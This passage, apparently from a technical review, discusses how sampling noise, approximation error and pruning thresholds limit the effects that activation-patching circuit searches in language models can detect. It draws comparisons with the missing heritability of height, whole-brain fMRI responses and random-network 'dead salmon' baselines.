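Sampling noise, approximation error and the pruning threshold can each limit how small an effect a method reports, but only sampling noise shrinks steadily as researchers add prompts. The table gives detection limits in logits for a single test with σ = 0.2. The approximation error has a standard deviation of 0.05 between components, and the pruning threshold is 0.1.

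| Method | 100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, no pruning threshold | 0.066 | 0.007 |
| Attribution, no pruning threshold | 0.177 | 0.165 |
| Exact patching, pruning threshold | 0.133 | 0.103 |

Approximation errors can also be systematic, in which case using more prompts doesn't correct them. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how much each head and MLP in OLMo-3-7B contributed to the activity associated with refusal. The contributions should have added up to the model's actual total, but their sum was 3.05 times as large. The calculation had left out a normalisation step that this family of models applies to each block's output, and including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. The original quality check had required only that the ratio be at least 0.90, so the inflated result passed.

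Adding prompts also helps little when the output measure is saturated. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the same kind of swap to Llama-3.1-8B, the change in the refusal score varied erratically, even in sign. The model already refused 83–100% of the harmful requests, so the score had almost no room to rise. The swap was working, because it consistently shifted a separate score for the model's moral judgement. A calculation on saved data showed that no feasible number of extra pairs would resolve the refusal result, so a larger experiment was unnecessary.

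When a method uses a pruning threshold instead of the critical level, adding prompts shrinks only the margin for misses, so the detection limit never falls below the threshold. Top-*k* selection makes this harder to see, because its effective threshold is the score of the last edge kept, which isn't known until the edges are ranked. A researcher who publishes a circuit of 400 edges should also publish that score, because readers otherwise can't tell how large an effect the selection may have removed.

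### Certified Interventional Fidelity

The calculations above need a value for σ. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers guarantees that do not. The researcher first declares an input distribution, which specifies the prompts a claim covers, and an intervention distribution, which specifies what to replace and how often. Each run must produce a score between 0 and 1. In a patching experiment that restores clean activity in a corrupted run, the score is the recovery

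$$\Delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{g_{\text{patch}}-g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corr}}}\right)$$

where *g* is the logit difference in the patched, corrupted or clean run. Clipping sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The claim concerns the average score over the declared distributions, and changing either of them changes the claim. In a test on an image classifier, a simplified version of the network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%.

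For a number of runs fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

$$n\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, this means 738 runs for ±0.05 and 18,445 for ±0.01. The detection limit is about 2ε, because a true average of that size nearly always gives an estimate more than ε above zero, so the interval excludes zero. With 18,445 runs, the limit is 0.02 on the recovery scale. On the indirect-object task, where the logit difference is about 3.56 on clean prompts and close to zero on suitable corrupted ones, that is roughly 0.07 logits. The worked example had a similar limit with 100 prompts.

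The guarantee requires many runs because it covers the worst possible spread. Scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation as high as 0.5, which here equals about 1.8 logits, nine times the value in the example. Searching over many components requires even more runs. Asiaee suggests dividing δ by the number of components, which means about 70,000 runs per edge for 30,000 edges and a precision of ±0.01.

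Researchers often watch results come in and stop when the answer looks clear. An ordinary 95% interval does not allow for this, because each look adds another chance of error. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which contain the true average at all sample sizes at once with 95% probability. The simplest version spreads the permitted error probability δ over all sample sizes, assigning 6δ/(π²*n*²) to size *n*. After 2,000 runs its half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single planned look.

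A second version, based on betting, adapts to the observed spread of the scores. For each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the candidate is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every candidate for which the gambler has reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, it excludes wrong candidates quickly.

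On GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the indirect-object task and found average recoveries of 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 runs, the betting intervals had half-widths of about 0.005. The number of runs needed to certify a recovery level also fell sharply:

| Circuit and level | Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, at least 0.90 | over 2,000 | 110 |
| 13 heads, at least 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
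| 13 heads, at least 0.95 | over 2,000 | 357 |

These results concern the large combined effects of whole circuits. Clipping can distort small effects. If a component has no average effect but its raw recoveries vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, clipping raises its average to about 0.02. With enough runs, a valid interval for the clipped average will exclude zero, and the component will appear to matter. Clipping would also largely hide heads that make the right answer less likely. Asiaee considers clipping often acceptable because extreme values may come from unnatural interventions. But for finding small effects, it would be better to rescale the raw effects from a fixed range that includes negative values. This keeps their sign, though doubling the width of the range quadruples the number of runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

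The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem to cause failures, then reweights the scores so that the average still refers to the declared distribution. This had no clear advantage in the tests on the image classifier, where ordinary random sampling needed a median of 1,217 runs to certify high fidelity, while two adaptive schemes needed 1,708 and 3,800.

### What a stated limit must name

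In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretability claim should specify the quantity it estimates, the class of interventions and the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. A detection limit needs the same details, because a component can be above the limit in one experiment and below it in another.

The direction of patching can greatly change the measured effect. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, one name mover head had an effect of 0.294 when they patched corrupted activity into a clean run, but 2.575 when they restored its clean activity in a corrupted run. The effects differ because the head's influence depends on what the rest of the network is doing. A head with a tenth of those effects would fall well below the 0.126 limit in the first experiment and well above it in the second.

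The choice of corrupted prompts also affects how closely the two directions of patching agree and which heads a search can find. When the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, the head rankings from the two directions had a rank correlation of 0.919. When the prompts contained no repeated name, the correlation fell to 0.509. Four heads that help to track the repeated name would have dropped out of the top 26 with the swapped names.

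A limit for patching components one at a time does not cover effects that appear only when several change together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a head A that feeds a head B. If *a* and *b* are their outputs, *a*<sub>0</sub> is the clean output of A, and B normally responds to A along a straight line, then one possible interaction is

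$$g=(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

When a researcher patches only B, A keeps its clean output, so the first factor is zero. When the researcher patches only A, B responds as usual, so *b* = *ma* + *c* and the second factor is zero. The interaction therefore has no effect in either experiment, however many prompts the researcher uses, but patching both heads at once can reveal it.

In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching single components never completely missed the interactions they considered. But in 171 of those runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as large, in mean square, when they patched both components. The practical importance of such interactions varies. On one connection in the indirect-object circuit, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. In the gene-activity models,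 by contrast, Kendiukhov found that in 10 of 16 comparisons the sum of the separate effects differed from the total effect by more than sampling error could explain.

The sample size should be the number of independent prompts. If 100 prompts come from ten templates and the effects within a template have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 18 independent prompts, and the detection limit in the example rises from 0.066 to 0.154. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for recognising what drones intend to do, accounts for such grouping. With 22 groups of eight observations, the smallest correlation it could detect with 80% power was 0.443, or 0.599 after correcting for seven tests. If all 176 observations had been independent, the uncorrected figure would have been about 0.21.

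A stated detection limit should also name the output measure. With the same 23 pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson's minimum detectable effect was 0.0238 for the refusal score and 0.0086 for the moral-judgement score.

Stated in full, the detection limit in the worked example is 0.126 logits. This is the smallest average effect on the logit difference that the search will find 95% of the time, using exact patching of single edges from corrupted into clean runs on 100 independent pairs of indirect-object prompts with a stated type of corruption. The limit assumes a spread of 0.2 logits, a test only for effects in the expected direction, a 5% chance of any false alarm across 30,000 edges, and no further pruning.

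## Why thresholds lose many small effects that add up

A detection limit applies to one component at a time. If a hundred components produce a behaviour together and each has an effect below the limit, a search can miss all of them. Geneticists and brain researchers have both encountered this problem in real data.

### A hundred edges with small effects

Suppose 100 of a network's 30,000 edges each raise the logit difference by 0.02, for a total of 2 logits, and the other 29,900 have no effect. As in the earlier example, effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, so averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 0.02, the same size as each nonzero effect.

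At the uncorrected threshold of 0.033, the test finds about 26 of the hundred real edges, along with about 1,495 edges that have no effect. Correcting for 30,000 tests raises the threshold to 0.093, which removes nearly all the false positives but also nearly all the real effects. Each real edge has about one chance in 7,600 of passing, and about 99 searches out of 100 will find none of them. Researchers who concluded that no edge matters would have overlooked a combined effect of 2 logits, more than half of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect-object task.

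The 26 edges that pass the uncorrected test look more important than they are. They tend to pass because their errors happened to be positive, so their measured effects average 0.045 logits rather than the true 0.02, and add up to about 1.2 logits rather than 0.52. Geneticists call this inflation the winner's curse.

With about 4,000 prompts, the corrected search would find 95 of the hundred. A pruning threshold of 0.05 would still discard them.

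### Patching the hundred together

If the effects simply add, patching all hundred edges at once changes the logit difference by 2. The standard error of this joint effect depends on whether the edges' effects rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. For *N* edges with an average effect of μ, a standard error of *s* each and an average correlation of ρ between pairs,

$$\frac{\text{joint effect}}{\text{standard error}}=\frac{N\mu}{s\sqrt{N+N(N-1)\rho}}$$

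When the effects vary independently, overestimates for some edges tend to offset underestimates for others. The total grows a hundredfold but its standard error grows only tenfold, to 0.2, so the joint effect is ten standard errors from zero. When the effects are fully correlated, every edge has an unusually large effect on the same prompts, so the errors don't cancel. The standard error then also grows a hundredfold, to 2, and the joint effect is as hard to detect as the effect of a single edge.

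| Average correlation between edges | Joint effect in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation limits how much grouping can help. When the correlation is 0.1, adding more edges of this size never raises the ratio above 3.2, but using more prompts would still help.

Full correlation between the edges seems unlikely in practice. It would give their joint effect a standard deviation of 20 logits across prompts, compared with 2 logits if the edges were independent. The groups of heads that Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched in GPT-2 small had standard deviations of about 1.3 to 2.4 logits.

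Researchers also have to know which edges to patch together. Patching all 30,000 would include the right hundred, but if the irrelevant edges vary just as much, and independently, the standard error would be about 3.5 logits, larger than the effect. Picking the hundred edges with the largest measured effects is no better, because even if none of the 30,000 edges had any effect, the top hundred measurements would add up to about 6 logits by chance. Researchers should choose the group on other grounds, or measure its joint effect on fresh prompts.

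All this assumes that the effects add, but in a network they may not. Suppose a later component responds fully as long as it receives at least 60 of the hundred signals. Patching any single edge then changes nothing, so the separate effects add up to zero, but patching all hundred removes the full 2 logits. Testing the edges one at a time would not reveal them, however many prompts were used. The sum of the separate effects can also overstate the joint effect. If the output measure reaches its floor once 50 edges are gone, the joint effect is only 1 logit, although the separate effects add up to 2.

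Small interactions can matter because there are so many pairs of edges. A hundred edges form 4,950 pairs. If patching any two edges together changes the output by 0.0002 logits more than their separate effects would predict, each interaction is only 1% of a single edge's effect, but together the interactions add another 0.99 logits. Kadu and colleagues measured a larger interaction on one connection, so 1% is plausible for edges that feed one another. Most pairs probably interact less, though, and some interactions would cancel.

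### The effective number of components

A single number can summarise how widely an effect is spread. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the causal effect of component *i*, the effective number of components is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i |e_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when one component accounts for the whole effect and *N* when *N* components contribute equally. Economists apply the same formula to market shares to measure the effective number of competing firms in an industry.

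For the hundred equal edges, the effects sum to 2 and their squares sum to 0.04, so the effective number is 2²/0.04 = 100. In a concentrated case, three edges might contribute 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 logits and ten others 0.02 each. The effects still sum to 2, but their squares sum to 1.264, so the effective number is about 3.2.

| How the edges divide 2 logits | Effective number | Logits from edges that the corrected search finds |
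|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, plus ten of 0.02 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| One of 1, plus fifty of 0.02 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| A hundred of 0.02 | 100 | practically 0 |

The effective number alone can be misleading, as in the middle row. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest effect, so the effective number is close to that of the concentrated case even though the search misses half of the total.

Noise makes the effective number hard to estimate. The formula gives about 19,000 when applied to the raw measurements of 30,000 edges with no effects. It gives about 17,000 for the concentrated case, because thousands of small measurement errors outweigh the three real effects. Pruning first creates the opposite error, because only large effects remain and the behaviour looks concentrated even when it isn't.

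A better approach is to measure the total directly with a joint patch, then estimate the sum of squares by subtracting the known noise variance from each squared measurement. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the corrected sum of squares would be 0.040, give or take about 0.001. The estimate of the effective number also depends on how precisely the joint patch measures the total, and it is valid only if the effects have the same sign and combine additively.

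### Detecting effects without locating them

Researchers who don't know which edges to group can still test whether all 30,000 measurements together look like noise. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, which is fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this observation into a general test. At each significance level *a*, it compares the fraction of tests that pass with the fraction expected by chance, then takes the largest standardised excess:

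$$\mathrm{HC}^*=\max_{0<a\le a_0}\frac{\sqrt n\,\big[(\text{fraction significant at }a)-a\big]}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tests and *a*<sub>0</sub> is an upper limit, often one half.

To find out when any such test can work, Donoho and Jin assumed that the *n* scores are independent and follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Most have a mean of zero, but a small fraction ε have a mean of μ. They described how rare and how weak these effects are with two numbers, β and *r*:

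$$\varepsilon=n^{-\beta},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{2r\ln n}$$

A larger β means fewer effects, and a larger *r* means stronger ones. With more and more tests, success depends on whether *r* exceeds a boundary:

$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[4pt]\left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

Above the boundary, the best test's combined rate of false alarms and misses tends to 0. Below it, the rate tends to 1, which is no better than guessing. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary and doesn't require β or *r* to be known in advance.

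The formula comes from counting how many scores exceed a cut-off of √(2*q* ln *n*). Ignoring slowly changing factors, noise puts *n*<sup>1−*q*</sup> scores above it, and real effects add *n* to the power 1 − β − (√*q* − √*r*)². Dividing the number added by the square root of the number due to noise gives the excess in standard deviations:

$$n^{(1+q)/2-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$$

The exponent is largest at *q* = 4*r*, which puts the best cut-off at twice the size of the effects. It is this high because scores from pure noise thin out faster than scores from real effects as the cut-off rises. The exponent there equals *r* − (β − ½), and if that is positive, the evidence grows with *n*. Once *r* exceeds ¼, that cut-off would lie beyond almost all the noise, so the best choice is *q* = 1 and the second formula applies.

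Effects must be larger to be identified individually than to be detected as a group. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, show that when *r* is below β, any method of separating real effects from noise makes about as many errors as there are real effects, so it does no better than declaring that there are none. Above β, most of the real effects can be identified, but identifying all of them without error requires *r* to exceed (1 + √(1 − β))². When *r* is between ρ*(β) and β, a researcher can tell that some effects exist but not which ones they are.

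For 100 effects among 30,000 edges, β is 0.553. With 100 prompts, the boundaries translate as follows.

| Goal | Boundary for *r* | Effect in standard errors | Effect in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell that some effects exist | 0.053 | 1.05 | 0.021 |
| Identify most of them | 0.553 | 3.4 | 0.068 |
| Identify all of them | 2.78 | 7.6 | 0.152 |

The hundred effects of 0.02 fall just short of the lowest boundary. An uncorrected test would flag about 21 more edges than the 1,500 expected by chance, but the chance count has a standard deviation of 38. With 625 prompts, the standard error drops to 0.008, so each effect is 2.5 standard errors. About 71 edges then exceed three standard errors, compared with about 40 from noise alone. That excess is nearly five standard deviations, which is clear evidence that some of the effects are real. But more than half of the 71 edges are false alarms, and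 the corrected search finds fewer than two of the hundred effects on average.

In a simulation with a million tests, Donoho and Jin gave 1,000 of them an effect of about 2 standard deviations. A Bonferroni correction would find about one in 2,000 such effects. Higher criticism still produced clearly different scores with and without the effects. Adding up the evidence from all tests equally, as R. A. Fisher's method does, fails in this model because the many tests without an effect add too much noise. Controlling the false discovery rate has the same detection boundary as Bonferroni, and both are weaker than higher criticism when β is below ¾.

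The boundaries describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, and smaller searches can do much worse near them. At β = ½ and *r* = 0.05, which is above the boundary, Donoho and Jin calculated an expected excess of only 1.6 standard deviations for a million tests. For ten billion tests it was 2.3, still below the approximate critical value of 2.5.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption for networks, because researchers usually measure every edge on the same prompts. Jin and Ke extended the detection boundary to correlated noise, provided that each score depends directly on only a few others and that the pattern of dependence is known. A difficult prompt that changes thousands of effects at once breaks the first condition. It could create an excess of high scores when there are no real effects, or hide an excess caused by real effects.

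The distribution of the noise also matters. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, compared the activity of 3,571 genes between two types of leukaemia. The probability of noise producing a score as high as theirs was about 0.00005 if they assumed the noise was normally distributed, but about 0.01 when they estimated it by shuffling the data. There was still evidence of real differences, but it was far weaker than the assumption of normal noise implied.

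If more than about √*n* components contribute, β falls below ½ and detection becomes easier. For 30,000 edges, √*n* is about 173. If 1,000 of those edges had effects of one standard error each, all with the same sign, and the errors were independent, the sum of all 30,000 scores would shift by 5.8 standard deviations, which is enough to detect the effects collectively.

### The missing heritability of height

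The best-documented case of a threshold missing many small effects comes from genetics. Studies of relatives suggest that genetic differences account for about 80% of the variation in human height, a proportion called heritability. To find the variants responsible, geneticists run genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of SNPs (positions where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA), usually one at a time. Because they run so many tests, they count a SNP as a finding only if its *p*-value is below 0.00000005.

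By 2010, such studies had examined tens of thousands of people and found about 50 variants, which together explained only about 5% of the variation. A search of more than 180,000 people raised the count to 180 regions, which together explained just over 10%, according to the review *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. No single variant explained more than 0.11%. Geneticists called the gap the missing heritability and proposed various explanations, including rare mutations and interactions between genes.

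Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, tested whether the missing variants were simply too weak to pass the threshold. They took 3,925 people who were not close relatives and fitted all 294,831 SNPs at once. They made no attempt to identify individual variants. Instead, they calculated how genetically similar each pair of people was across all the SNPs:

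$$A_{jk}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{(x_{ij}-2p_i)(x_{ik}-2p_i)}{2p_i(1-p_i)}$$

In this formula, *x*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of one version of SNP *i* that person *j* carries, *p*<sub>i</sub> is how common that version is, and *N* is the number of SNPs. If many SNPs influence height, pairs with a higher *A* should be slightly closer in height. The expected squared difference between two people is

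$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_j-y_k)^2\big]=2\sigma_P^2-2\sigma_g^2A_{jk}$$

where σ²<sub>P</sub> is the total variance of height and σ²<sub>g</sub> is the part that the SNPs explain. Yang and colleagues excluded anyone whose similarity to another participant exceeded 0.025, so each pair carries almost no information. But there are 7.7 million pairs. A more precise method based on the same model gave an estimate of 45%, with a standard error of 8 points.

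The joint fit therefore explained about nine times as much variation as the published variants, with a far smaller sample than those used to find them. This was possible because it estimated only a total, σ²<sub>g</sub>, which is in effect a sum of squared effects and can be estimated accurately from much less data than any one effect.

Imperfect markers could plausibly explain the remaining gap between 45% and 80%. The tested SNPs mostly serve as markers for the variants that affect height, because people tend to inherit nearby variants together. They track those variants imperfectly, especially if the causal variants are rarer than the markers. Correcting for an average mismatch raised the estimate to 54%. Assuming that the causal variants were uncommon raised it to 84%, though with a standard error of 16 points. Yang and colleagues presented this explanation as consistent with the data,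 but not proven.

Yang and colleagues checked whether ancestry or distant family ties could link genetic similarity to height through shared environments. Adjusting for up to ten measures of ancestry hardly changed the result. Distant relatives should be similar on all their chromosomes, but the researchers found no correlation between similarity on one chromosome and similarity on another. In simulations with 2,000 causal variants and a true heritability of 80%, the method estimated 82% when the SNPs included those variants and 68% when they did not.

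*Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* applied the method to 14,419 African-American adults and obtained nearly the same figure, 44.7%. The paper still questioned whether the method has enough power with so many SNPs, and whether low levels of hidden relatedness bias the estimate. Yang (2011) later analyzed 11,586 people and again found about 45%. It also reported that each chromosome explained variation in proportion to its length, as one would expect if the effects were thinly spread.

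The most convincing confirmation came when samples grew large enough to find the variants individually. At the standard threshold, it takes about 45,000 people to have a 90% chance of finding a variant that explains 0.1% of the variation. If 10,000 variants equally shared 45% of the variation, it would take about a million people to have the same chance of finding any given one. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and found 12,111 independent variants.

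| Search | People | Variants identified | Variation in height explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early single-variant searches | tens of thousands | about 50 | about 5% |
| Larger single-variant search | over 180,000 | 180 | just over 10% |
| Joint fit by Yang and colleagues | 3,925 | none | 45% |
| Search by Yengo and colleagues | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |

The last figure is for people of European ancestry whose data was not used in the search, so the winner's curse cannot have inflated it. It largely confirms the estimate Yang and colleagues made twelve years earlier. In other populations, the same variants explained only about 10–20%. Yengo and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how common the variants are and how well the markers track them, because the variants' effects were similar across populations.

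The variants are numerous but concentrated in 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome. Those segments account for nearly all the heritability due to common SNPs in people of European ancestry, while segments around a matched random set of SNPs accounted for only about 27% of that heritability. The variants also cluster near genes known to cause disorders of skeletal growth. Smaller samples were enough to identify the relevant biological pathways, but not the specific genes and variants.

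### Brain scans averaged over a hundred runs

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Researchers typically compare the signal with the timing of a task and colour in the places where the match passes a significance threshold. The resulting maps usually show a few active regions, but the rest of the brain may also be involved.

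In 2012, Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues challenged this conclusion by scanning three people for an unusually large number of runs, 100 each, of a simple task that combined a flickering pattern with a test of attention. Averaging 100 runs reduces independent noise to a tenth of its level in one run. The researchers also allowed the response to take a different shape in each region, whereas standard analyses look for one expected shape. They found signal changes linked to the timing of the task in over 95% of the brain.

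The earlier study had only three participants, but a later one found the same pattern across several tasks. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (2023) reports significant changes in nearly all regions, including some that nobody expected to play a role. The regions traditionally associated with each task still responded most strongly. Scans of people at rest showed no such rhythm at the task's frequency, which makes an artefact of the scanner or the analysis less likely.

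The rest condition does not rule out every alternative, because a task can also change breathing, heart rate or alertness, and any of these could alter blood oxygen across the whole brain in time with the task. Even if neurons caused the signal, a region might respond to the task without helping to perform it. The scans show that small responses are widespread, but only an intervention could establish that they contribute to what the person does.

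### What carries over to neural networks

In both genetics and interpretability, a strict threshold produced a short list of findings when many more effects existed. A small circuit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is concentrated. To judge that, researchers need to know how much of the total effect the circuit leaves unexplained. Geneticists knew their findings were incomplete because studies of relatives had given them a separate estimate of the total. Interpretability researchers can also measure a total, by patching every component at once, but interactions may prevent them from dividing the remainder among individual components.

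Neither case shows that networks spread their behaviours in this way. Genetic variation and trained networks have very different origins, and a trait that depends on 12,000 variants is little evidence of how many edges make a model refuse a request. The measures also differ. Heritability concerns differences between people, so a gene that everyone needs to grow contributes nothing to it if everyone has the same version. Patching one edge measures what that edge does in a particular model.

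Sampling noise should also be less of a problem in networks than in genetics, because the example with a hundred edges needs about 4,000 prompts, while geneticists needed millions of volunteers.

One result from a model of gene activity looks like a computation spread across many components. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well they matched known links between genes. Disabling the top 50 had no significant effect on the model's predictions of what happens when a gene is switched off, while disabling 20 random heads slightly worsened them. Kendiukhov attributes this to redundancy across the network. But the ranking may have favoured heads that do not matter for this task, in which case the result is weak evidence of how widely the computation is spread across the other heads.

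## Blank and repeat measurements of the noise

The worked examples so far assumed that an edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. A real detection limit needs a measured value. Chemists get theirs from blanks and repeated measurements, and interpretability researchers have begun to collect both. But the researchers have measured several kinds of variation, and only some of them can be used as σ.

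### Randomised networks as blanks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake in a search through 30,000 edges would flag 1,500 irrelevant ones.

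*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, argues that interpretability methods need a similar check. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any mechanism a method finds in it is a false positive. The paper lists several earlier cases. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision still looked plausible after researchers randomised the classifier's weights, and sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

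The paper's own tests use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activity. Probes told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer of BERT, an early language model. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the trained model did not beat them by a statistically significant margin at any layer. When the probes read parts of speech instead, the trained model had a significant advantage only in the middle layers. Random layers preserve much of the information about which words a sentence contains, which is often all a probe needs to do well.

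A single random copy can't show how much the scores of random copies vary. If *T* is the score on the trained model and *T*<sub>b</sub> the score on the *b*-th of *B* random copies, the *p*-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With *B* random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.5 for one network and 0.048 for 20. A corrected search through 30,000 edges needs a *p*-value of one in 600,000 for each edge, so testing the edges separately would take about 600,000 random networks. Recording only the highest edge score in each random network requires far fewer. If an edge in the trained model beats the highest scores of 19 random networks, its *p*-value for the whole search is 0.05.

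One kind of blank isn't enough either, because each kind removes something different. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a family of them.

| Blank | What a better score on the real model suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed to the result |
| Random layers, trained word embeddings | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block random, the rest trained | That block's training matters |
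| Activity rotated at random | The result depends on particular neurons or directions |
| Shuffled labels | The link with the labels is not chance |
| Partly trained model | The result emerged later in training |

The choice of baseline mattered in a test on the small model Pythia-160m, where probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through random layers, probes still explained about 38%. Probes on the final trained layers did significantly better, so those layers had learned something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would also have credited them with what the embeddings already explained.

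A fully random network is a poor source of σ for causal effects. It has no learned preference for "Mary" over "John", so patching may change its output far less or far more than it changes the trained model's. It is like a blank of pure water, whereas a good chemical blank contains everything in the sample except the substance being measured. The random directions that Reblitz-Richardson swapped inside a trained model are closer to a good blank. Random networks are more useful for checking a whole procedure, provided that the researcher compares the right quantity. Top-*k* selection returns *k* edges from any network, so the size of the circuit can't distinguish a trained network from a random one, but its faithfulness might.

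### How much effects vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues made the repeat measurements that come closest to supplying σ. They patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time and recorded each edge's exact effect on each prompt pair. They used the indirect-object task and the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year" with a later date. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompt pairs was often about half its average. For edge attribution patching (EAP) scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

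These ratios are relevant to the earlier open question of whether small effects also have small spreads. The earlier formula gives the number of prompts each ratio requires.

| Spread divided by average effect | Prompts for a single test | Prompts for a search through 30,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 40 |
| 2 | 43 | 160 |

In practice, researchers would need more than three or ten prompts, because they also have to estimate the spread. But a noise-to-effect ratio of 0.5 implies that sampling noise is a minor obstacle for exact patching, since with 100 independent prompts the standard error would be 5% of the effect. Méloux and colleagues describe the signal-to-noise ratio of attribution scores as often below 1, but that is the ratio for one prompt, and averaging over 100 raises it tenfold.

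The ratio of 0.5 is only typical, and it can't hold for an edge whose average effect is zero, which is the case that sets the critical level. So researchers should estimate σ for each edge from their own prompts. For attribution scores, the spread between prompts also leaves out part of the error, because EAP's average scores were generally lower than the exact effects, and a consistent underestimate doesn't show up as spread.

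### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much the finished circuit changes when the data changes. They used a bootstrap, which simulates collecting new data by drawing prompts at random from the existing set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one. They did this 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each resampled set. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average index was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

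The average covers GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The third task, subject–verb agreement, requires the model to choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

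Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples to be called stable. Only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this minimum. When they varied the settings on that task, seven of the eight circuits had a single edge. The eighth had 21 edges, but these did not include the single edge from the typical circuit. A method that always returns only its strongest edge is perfectly stable but can't detect anything weaker.

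The low figures for Llama also need careful interpretation. On the indirect-object task, its bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of the prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-2 small. Circuits that matched the model better might vary less.

Sampling noise may not explain all the variation. Circuits from newly generated datasets had an average index of 0.790, and those from paraphrased prompts 0.799. In theory, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so the experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for the indirect-object task also disagreed with the model far less often on new datasets (15% of prompts) than in the bootstrap (66%).

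Analytical choices had at least as large an effect as the data. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of attribution method, averaging rule and replacement activity on the Greater-Than task in the instruction-trained Llama. Six produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts, but two of those six had an index below 0.1 when compared with the most typical circuit. On the indirect-object task in the base Llama model, circuit size ranged from 5 to 448 edges. When they changed many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

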